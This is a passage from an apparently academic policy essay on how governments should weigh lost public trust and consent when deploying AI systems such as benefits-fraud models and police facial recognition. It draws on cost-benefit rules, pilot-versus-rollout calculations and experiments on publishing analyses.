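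If O'Neill is right, a fall in trust is not always a loss. Suppose 60% of claimants trust a benefits agency's fraud model, which wrongly accuses one in ten of the people it flags. A newspaper reports the errors, and trust falls to 30%. Claimants who no longer trust the model benefit, because they will check their letters and appeal, and the agency will have to correct more of its mistakes. A calculation that counted every lost point of trust as a loss would treat the newspaper's report as harmful and favour an agency that kept its errors secret.

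But some people will overreact and stop claiming a benefit that the agency would have paid them. Others will come to distrust a neighbouring agency with a sound system, as people in Longoni and colleagues' experiments did. These losses are real, and they result from the faulty model, not from the news about it. The agency should have counted them against launching the model.

O'Neill's account gives deployers less help with mistaken distrust. An institution that deserves trust can still fail to get it, as the makers of that vaccine did. She advises giving people simple evidence they can use. She trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without question, which makes the shop vulnerable to her. A benefits agency could do something similar by promising to suspend any demand that a claimant disputes, and to pay a fixed sum whenever the demand turns out to be wrong,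 which would rarely happen if the agency's model were accurate.

### Would a loud minority get a veto?

Counting distrust might seem to let a small group of determined objectors stop any deployment. Gikay answers a related claim, that overt surveillance needs the consent of each person it affects. Fussey and Murray had argued that the police's signs didn't obtain informed consent, partly because they gave people no way to refuse. Gikay replies that the government's code of practice compares consent to surveillance with policing by consent, which depends on broad public support. He adds that if everyone in view had to agree, most ordinary public cameras would have to be removed too.

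Gikay is right that an individual has no veto, and counting distrust as a cost doesn't create one. If only 50 of Happyville's 1,000 residents were frightened and each would pay $1,000 for treatment, relieving their fear would be worth at most $50,000, too little to justify a $400,000 treatment system. Unlike a count of complaints or protesters, a random survey gives loud and quiet objectors the same weight. But broad support has to be the support of a particular community. Newham's councillors and a national sample gave different answers about the cameras, and Gikay's argument doesn't settle which of them the police should follow.

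### Groups with little trust left to lose

Adding up lost trust creates a worse problem for groups that already distrust the deployer. Take two districts of 100,000 adults each, one with an average trust in the police of 8 out of 10 and the other with an average of 2. Suppose cameras would lead to the same number of arrests in each district and reduce trust by a quarter. The first district would lose 2 points per person, or 200,000 points in all, and the second would lose half a point per person, or 50,000. A planner who minimised the total loss would put the cameras in the second district, where people trust the police less.

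That result rewards the police for having already lost the second district's trust. If past misconduct caused the low score, each new wrong would make the next one seem less harmful. Adding up the points also gives every point of trust the same weight. But people with little trust can still have a lot of cooperation to withdraw, like the Black Americans who doubted that the police would take a burglary seriously but would have reported it anyway. HM Treasury already gives extra weight to a pound that goes to a poor household. If a lost point of trust counted for more than four times as much in the second district as in the first, the planner would put the cameras in the first, but nobody has measured what the right weight would be.

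Distrustful people are also easier to overlook. According to *From trust to trustworthiness*, some groups in rich countries, including children from racialised and low-income communities, avoid tap water whether or not it meets legal standards. Manny Teodoro and his co-authors found that people who drink bottled water are less likely to take part in politics, L&S Magazine reports. Teodoro's explanation is that someone who thinks the government is incompetent or evil sees no reason to participate. If he is right, an agency that relied on complaints, consultations or votes would hear least from the people who distrust it.

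Analysts may also dismiss what distrustful people say. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, criticises an Amnesty International report on predictive policing for relying on interviews with an unrepresentative group strongly predisposed against the police. That objection is fair if the report used the interviews to estimate how many people in Britain distrust these tools, but it is a poor reason to ignore what the interviewees said had happened to them, because bad experiences of the police may have caused their hostility.

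### Does opposition fade?

In 2002 London's transport authority announced cameras on buses with a poster of floating eyes and the slogan "Secure Beneath the Watchful Eyes". The head of the campaign group Privacy International called it "acutely disturbing". Two decades later, Gikay writes, people widely accept CCTV as essential for solving crimes. Big Brother Watch similarly opposed the airport gates that check faces against passports, which many travellers now regard as a privilege. Gikay expects police facial recognition to follow the same course as its benefits become clearer.

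His examples are technologies that won acceptance, but others have lost it. American cities rented licence-plate readers and cancelled the contracts after learning who could search the data. Opt-outs from sharing English health records have not fallen since 2021. Some of the people who accept CCTV may also be resigned to it, since they can hardly avoid it. Even where opposition fades, the losses in the meantime still count.

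A 2023 experiment tested whether experience changes opinions of government by algorithm. The researchers hired American workers through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk, and told each one that either an algorithm or a named person had chosen their task. Some were told they had got the better-paid task they wanted, and others that they were less suitable for it, but everyone in fact did the same work, rating short expert comments. The comments each worker read were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable to AI, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, 1,502 of the workers answered a survey, seemingly from a different employer, on whether algorithms should replace officials in decisions about parole, food stamps, police patrols and other matters.

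Working under an algorithm made no detectable difference to these opinions, whether it had treated the worker well or badly. But workers did notice it, since those assigned by an algorithm were less satisfied and put in less effort. An agency's polls could therefore stay the same while people became less cooperative.

The favourable comments raised support by 12 percentage points for using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and the unfavourable ones lowered it by 8. Sceptics became more favourable after reading about the benefits, and supporters became less so after reading about the risks. But neither kind of comment had much effect on opinions about parole and restraining orders, which were among the uses people liked least to begin with.

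The experiment suggests that familiarity alone won't end opposition, although one short task is a weak test of how twenty years of bus cameras might change opinion. The result fits Gikay's view better if acceptance depends on people learning about benefits. But people can also learn about faults, and the workers changed their minds in both directions. Their views of algorithms in punishment hardly changed, so a police force has less reason than a planning office to expect explanation to win people over.

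### Which distrust has a claim to be counted?

The distrust in Happyville rests on a factual mistake, but some distrust of AI does not. The Londoners who objected to the cameras because they thought of their face as part of their identity were objecting to what the police may rightfully do, which is a question of legitimacy. Their objection deserves consideration because the police hold power over them. Other people's values may outweigh it, but evidence about accuracy can't show that it is mistaken.

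| Kind of distrust | Example | What to count | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well founded | Dutch parents' distrust of the tax office | The harm done, and people's withdrawal afterwards | The deployer's conduct caused both |
| Based on a mistake of fact | Belief that the cameras store every face | Fear and avoidance that remain after a fair explanation | People bear these effects whether or not they are right |
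| Based on a deliberate falsehood | Rumour that polio vaccine sterilises Muslims | The likely effects, and the cost of countering the falsehood | The harm is real, but giving way would reward the lie |
| Based on values | Objection to police scanning faces at all | The objection, by how many hold it and how strongly | People under a power have a say in its use |

Distrust based on a deliberate falsehood is the hardest case, because the falsehood does not make the harm any smaller. Pakistani children caught polio after their parents believed a rumour. An agency that expects such a rumour should plan for the likely harm and spend money on countering the rumour. If it abandons a sound system, it avoids the harm this time but teaches others that spreading rumours works.

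Deployers will be tempted to call well-founded distrust mistaken, because they could then give it less weight. Portney's director could rule out the suspicion of doing this because several of the ten experts worked for a campaign group that would have wanted to find a danger. A police force could do the same by letting its critics choose some of the people who test its cameras. It would then have better grounds for calling any remaining fear of errors mistaken.

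## How should a decision-maker weigh a loss that is hard to measure?

An agency may know whose distrust to count but have only a rough range for how much public acceptance its AI system will lose. It has to weigh that range against savings it knows fairly exactly. Governments already have rules for weighing effects that nobody can put a monetary value on, though they wrote most of these rules for pollution, transport and safety.

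### What the official rules ask for

Circular A-4, the main American rulebook, is the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on comparing a regulation's benefits and costs. The office updated it in 2023, then rescinded that version in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 one, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records. Under the 2003 text, regulators who think unquantified effects may be important should work out how large those effects would have to be to change the decision, a method also known as break-even analysis.

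In Executive Order 13563 (2011), President Obama directed agencies to quantify benefits and costs as accurately as possible. He also let them consider values that are difficult or impossible to quantify, including equity, human dignity, fairness and distributive effects. The order does not name trust or consent, though a regulator could argue that fairness covers part of them. The White House's primer for agencies, *Circular A-4 Regulatory Impact Analysis*, likewise calls only for "a reasoned determination that the benefits justify the costs", which leaves room for judgement.

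These requirements have since become weaker. According to the Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism*, the Trump administration has effectively replaced the benefit-cost test for new rules with a narrower comparison of costs and cost savings. An October 2025 memo also dropped the analysis for repealing rules that officials consider plainly unlawful. If a rule protected public trust by restricting an AI system, a test that counts only costs would include the rule's expense but not the trust it protected.

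Circular A-4 covers regulations, so an agency buying an AI system follows different instructions. The budget office issued the current instructions in April 2025, replacing the 2024 memo that Abiri describes as still in force. The 2025 memo is strictest about high-impact AI, which means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system and assess its purpose, expected benefit, data and likely effects. It must also give people a way to appeal and, where appropriate, seek the public's views. Although its title includes "Public Trust", the memo doesn't require agencies to estimate how much trust a system might lose.

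Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act places a similar duty on public bodies, and on some private firms, that use high-risk AI. Their assessment must describe whom the system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and how anyone can complain. The assessment concerns harm to the people affected, so a deployer could complete it without considering a loss of confidence among everyone else. Elsewhere, the Act generally requires companies that test high-risk systems on people in real-world conditions to get their informed consent, with an exception for law enforcement where asking would make the test impossible.

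British officials have the most room to consider legitimacy. *The Green Book (2026)*, the UK government's guide to appraisal, tells them to put a monetary value on the effects they can, count those they can't value this way and describe the rest in words. Its table of typical costs and benefits includes wages, greenhouse gases, national security and fraud, but not trust, consent or legitimacy. However, it gives "social acceptability" as an example of a constraint, alongside legal requirements and ethical standards, and officials should drop any option that fails a constraint before they study its costs and benefits in detail. A department could therefore weigh lost acceptance as a cost against an option's gains, or reject the option because of it regardless of the gains, but the rules don't require either.

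### Putting an estimate in the sum

The usual argument for putting a number on such a loss is that leaving it out amounts to valuing it at zero. The UK government gives this reason for pricing the risk of death. It also prices carbon emissions, using the cost of meeting the country's legal targets for cutting them. Trust could be priced the same way. If Parliament required that automation not reduce take-up of a benefit, the cheapest way to meet that requirement would show how much it costs to protect each percentage point of take-up. Every department could then use the same figure rather than choosing a convenient one.

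A poor estimate can decide the question without anyone noticing. Take the invented fraud model from the break-even example, which saves a benefits agency £20 million a year and costs society £1,000 for each eligible person it frightens off. The invented panel of experts expected take-up among four million people to fall by 0.4 or 0.6 percentage points, depending on how the analyst averaged their answers. A 0.4-point fall would cost £16 million, leaving a net benefit of £4 million a year, while a 0.6-point fall would cost £24 million, leaving a net loss of £4 million. A minister who saw only the final total wouldn't know that it depended on the choice of averaging formula.

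In *The price of everything*, the economist John Kay (2019) argues that invented numbers get in the way of informed judgement about what matters in each case. Supporters of HS2, the high-speed railway from London to Birmingham, commissioned a study that found it worthwhile, but consultants for its opponents used the same official method and reached the opposite answer. When a commission considered where to build a new London airport around 1970, its preferred site threatened a Norman church in the village of Stewkley. The analysts valued the loss mainly by the church's insurance value, £50,000.

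Kay doesn't reject the method entirely. He admires a 1962 study of London's Victoria Line, which found that the time saved by passengers and the reduced congestion would be worth far more than the line would cost. Those benefits could be measured, unlike a village's loss of its medieval church. But leaving the church out of the total would have valued it at nothing, so his example doesn't show that the commission should have done that. A fairer lesson is that the analysts should have shown the total with and without the £50,000, and explained that the figure was the price of a building.

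### Listing the loss beside the sum

A decision-maker can also leave the loss unpriced and describe it next to the total. The Green Book's recommended summary table has a column for this. Officials should not reject an option merely because its priced benefits are smaller than its priced costs, since its unpriced benefits may make up the difference. With this approach, officials don't have to pretend to know the size of the loss, and the judgement stays with a minister whom voters can remove.

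But a loss described only in words has no fixed weight. The Institution of Civil Engineers welcomes the attention to unpriced benefits but warns that it could make decisions more subjective and political. A minister could cite "possible loss of public confidence" to stop a project she dislikes and ignore the same words for one she favours. Officials may also list trust only where it helps the project, as the Home Office did when it appraised a law on facial recognition. The Green Book's advice on unpriced effects has a similar slant. It suggests working out how large an unpriced benefit would have to be for a project to break even, but doesn't mention doing the same for an unpriced cost.

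Listing the loss works better when officials compare several versions of a system than when they ask whether to have it at all. Suppose the agency could pay staff £4 million a year to read each file before the fraud model's accusation goes out, and expects this to keep 16,000 more people claiming. The check costs £250 for each claimant it keeps, and a minister can judge whether that is good value without putting a price on trust. If the true number were only 8,000, the cost would be £500 each, half of what each claim is worth to society. The Green Book recommends this kind of comparison for defence, where officials can't price security and so look for the best way to provide it.

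### Treating consent as a limit

A decision-maker using either of the first two methods would probably deploy the fraud model if it saved £200 million instead of £20 million. People who regard consent as a limit don't accept that a larger saving can make up for a lack of consent. Abiri's case for making legitimacy a separate aim of regulation comes close to this view. But a government can trade one aim against another, and he doesn't claim that no gain could outweigh legitimacy.

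In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement that is closer to a true limit. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. They would lift the ban only when there was both broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely and "strong public buy-in". Even unanimous scientific agreement would not lift the ban without public support, and the statement makes no exception for large benefits.

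Setting a limit makes most sense where a harm could be irreversible and affect everyone, because people can't escape it and a government can't compensate them later. A limit also protects officials from their own reasoning, since a police force that may trade a little goodwill for a few arrests can find a good case for doing so each time. The CIA's pledge not to use vaccination campaigns as cover removes a similar temptation.

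A limit set by public approval still requires someone to measure whether the public has consented. The October 2025 statement doesn't define "strong" or specify which public must agree. A 60% threshold would make a system with 59% support unlawful no matter how many lives it saved, and would allow one with 61% even if it treated the other 39% badly. The result also depends on whose votes count, as the Swiss votes on nuclear waste showed.

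A limit of this kind also favours the existing system. Nobody asked benefits claimants to consent to the delays and mistakes of human officials. In Wuttke and colleagues' British experiment, people given descriptions of human officials handling welfare claims rated their trust in government below the middle of the scale. If only new systems need consent, people may be stuck with a worse old one. The Green Book guards against this in ordinary appraisals by requiring officials to set out the costs and risks of carrying on as before.

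Limits on how an agency may act avoid most of these problems. For example, an agency could be barred from demanding repayment until a person has read the file, and an auditor could check compliance without a poll. This rule would have stopped some of the worst practices in the Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices based on a computer's calculation alone. It protects people against the kind of treatment that most often makes them withdraw consent, though it doesn't establish that the public consents.

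### Handing the question to someone else

A deployer bears only part of the loss it causes, so it may be the wrong body to weigh that loss. A legislature answers to nearly everyone who would bear it. Abiri adds that who makes a rule affects whether people accept it. He would leave the rules for important AI systems to institutions the public already regards as entitled to make them, such as parliaments and regulators, with reviews on a fixed timetable. Less consequential systems would need only publication and registration.

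Citizens' panels are a smaller version of the same idea. Organisers choose a group that resembles the population, brief its members with arguments from each side and let them deliberate with a moderator. Abiri thinks panels add to public acceptance only if the choice of members is credible, the proceedings are public and the authority has to adopt the panel's conclusions or explain why not. Without these conditions, people see the panel as a formality. He cites Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, as an example of the limits of good procedure. The board can make those decisions fairer, but it can't justify the company's power over speech.

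Panel members spend several days learning from experts, which is the main strength of panels but also makes the members less representative of the public. Their verdict shows what the public might think if everyone had that experience, but the people who will opt out or stop claiming have not had it. If a panel approves the fraud model after hearing how its appeals work, the agency still has little reason to expect claimants to read the letter calmly.

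Legislatures are slow, and a technology may spread while they deliberate. The London airport commission recommended a site in 1971 after what Kay calls the most thorough cost-benefit analysis ever undertaken, and politicians then put off the decision for some fifty years. The Court of Appeal found fault with British police use of facial recognition in 2020, but ministers began consulting on a new law only in December 2025. They announced a fivefold increase in camera vans while the consultation was still open, and have yet to introduce a bill. Legislatures also represent majorities better than they represent the people the cameras scan most often.

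Even a law that works as intended may raise acceptance for poor reasons, because passing it can strengthen the belief that power is rightful without making the power more rightful. Abiri cites a study in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang, in which people regarded policies as more legitimate when the government followed legal forms, even without independent courts or guarantees of rights. This held for censorship of online speech too, though fair and respectful treatment had a larger effect.

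A government can combine methods. Parliament could guarantee an appeal and require a person to read each file, since those rules apply to every agency and don't depend on a forecast. The agency could then list the remaining loss beside its savings and calculate the break-even point. It would include an estimate of the loss in the total only if the answer stayed the same across the range of estimates. If the answer changed within the range, as it does for the fraud model, the agency would have good reason to ask a panel or try the system on a small scale first.

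### Trying it on a small scale first

A decision-maker can sometimes wait for better evidence. The following example is invented, and all the figures are in the same unit. An agency could introduce an AI system everywhere and gain 10 a year for two years. There is a 30% chance that the public will turn against it, causing a lasting loss of 60 that the agency can't undo by withdrawing the system. The expected value is:

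20 − 0.3 × 60 = 2

The agency could instead spend the first year on a pilot covering a tenth of the country. The pilot gains 1. If the public turns against it, the loss is a tenth as large, 6, and the agency stops. If all goes well, which has a 70% chance, the agency introduces the system everywhere in the second year and gains 10. The expected value is:

1 − 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 10 = 1 − 1.8 + 7 = 6.2

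The pilot is worth three times as much, although the agency gives up most of the first year's gain. It is worth more because the agency can stop before most of the damage happens. Economists call this ability to stop a real option, by analogy with a financial contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy later.

The 30% is a guess, and the Green Book warns that calculations like this can make guessed probabilities look precise. But the agency can check how much the guess matters. With these figures, the pilot is better than an immediate roll-out if the chance of public rejection is above about 20%, and better than doing nothing if it is below about 69%. The pilot is therefore the best of the three options even if an official can't say whether the chance is 25% or 45%.

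A pilot also depends on two conditions that are harder to guarantee. The first is that a failure does only limited damage. People who read about a faulty algorithm in one state expected trouble from another state's algorithm, so a scandal in a pilot might damage trust across the whole country. If it caused the full loss of 60, the pilot would be worth 1 − 18 + 7 = −10. The agency would have taken the whole risk for a tenth of the first year's gain, and an immediate roll-out, worth 2, would have been better. The two plans are equal when a failed pilot causes a loss of 20, a third of the full loss.

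A project can also lose public acceptance before any pilot begins, as England's plan to collect family doctors' records did. An agency may lower that risk by asking people to agree only to the pilot. The Swedish towns that allowed feasibility studies for a nuclear waste repository agreed only to the studies, and the arrangement let them refuse the repository afterward.

The second condition is that the agency notices the public's reaction in time. Suppose it notices the trouble during the pilot only half the time. The other half of the time, it introduces the system everywhere and suffers the full loss.

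| Plan | Expected gain | Expected loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce everywhere at once | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Pilot, with a failure that stays small | 8 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| Pilot, with a failure that causes the full loss | 8 | 18 | −10 |
| Pilot that reveals trouble half the time | 9.5 | 9.9 | −0.4 |

To be worth more than an immediate roll-out, the pilot has to reveal trouble at least 68% of the time. That is hard to achieve when lost trust appears late and a survey in a tenth of the country can easily miss a small change. The Metropolitan Police reported no measure of trust from its Croydon camera pilot, and without one a force can't learn from a pilot that it should stop because of lost trust. An agency that wants the benefit of a pilot should decide beforehand what it will measure, what result would make it stop, and who can enforce that decision.

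### Does publishing the calculation change trust?

An agency that has weighed the loss must also decide whether to show the public how it did so. The history of cost-benefit analysis gives one reason to do so. Officials in bodies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and harbours, developed the modern method in the mid-twentieth century. In *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* (2007), the historian Theodore Porter traces its standard, impersonal rules to political pressures on those agencies, since officials who had to follow fixed rules were harder to accuse of favouritism.

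Baron and Gurmankin, in *Cost-benefit analysis can increase trust in decision makers*, tested whether people trust a decision-maker more for weighing benefits as well as costs. In the first of four online experiments, 95 people read about a safety device that would add $50 to the price of a car. One agency looked only at the cost, while another also found out how many injuries the device would prevent. Both then made the same decision. On average, people trusted the second agency more, and more still if it had also compared the device with other safety features. When both agencies had refused to require the device and injured drivers sued, people would have made the agency that looked only at cost pay each victim an average of $504,000, compared with $440,000 for the other agency.

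Comparing alternatives raised trust even among people who disagreed with the decision, which makes the result useful to a deployer with a divided public. The gain appeared again in an experiment about health insurance. In another experiment, hearing that economists had found benefits and no harm made people more willing to leave decisions about procedures such as cloning to an agency that wouldn't ban them. But two of the 95 people in the first experiment, and six of the 102 in the insurance one, clearly trusted the more analytical body less.

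To earn trust, the agency also had to act on what it learned. When the device was better value than features already in cars and the agency still refused to require it, the agency earned no significant extra trust for knowing about the comparison. Similarly, a police force that published an honest estimate of lost trust and then deployed the AI system anyway might gain nothing from its openness.

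Baron and Gurmankin's participants always compared a careless agency with a careful one, and most people would prefer the careful one whatever method it used. A claimant normally sees only one agency. In an earlier study by Viscusi, people eligible for jury service each judged a single car company that had decided against a safety improvement. They were no more lenient if the company had carried out a cost-benefit analysis, and they awarded higher damages when it had put a higher value on a life. Baron and Gurmankin reply that about 90% of them awarded punitive damages anyway, so any leniency would have been hard to detect. Both results could be right if people like careful analysis in general but resent seeing a price put on the harm done to a victim.

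*Cost-Benefit Analysis and Public Sector Trust* (2017), by the legal scholar Edward Stiglitz, reports an experiment based on a deregulatory action in environmental policy. Cost-benefit analysis greatly increased trust, but only among people he classed as elites, and only when it came with reasonableness review, an outside check on whether the agency's reasoning holds up. Without that check, an agency's own declaration that the benefits justify the costs was apparently not credible. If the result applies to AI, publishing a calculation would mainly reassure people like those who wrote it and do little for the claimants whose trust the agency is most likely to lose.

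None of these experiments included an estimate of lost trust among the costs. A benefits agency that expects its system to frighten off 16,000 eligible people would do better to publish what it changed to reduce that number, how far take-up would have to fall before it withdrew the system, and which outside body would check. Announcing only that the savings are worth the loss would describe its reasoning accurately, but some of those 16,000 people would read the announcement. Abiri warns that disclosing failings without a way to put them right can lower trust, and a promise to withdraw the system gives readers a way to hold the agency to its figures.
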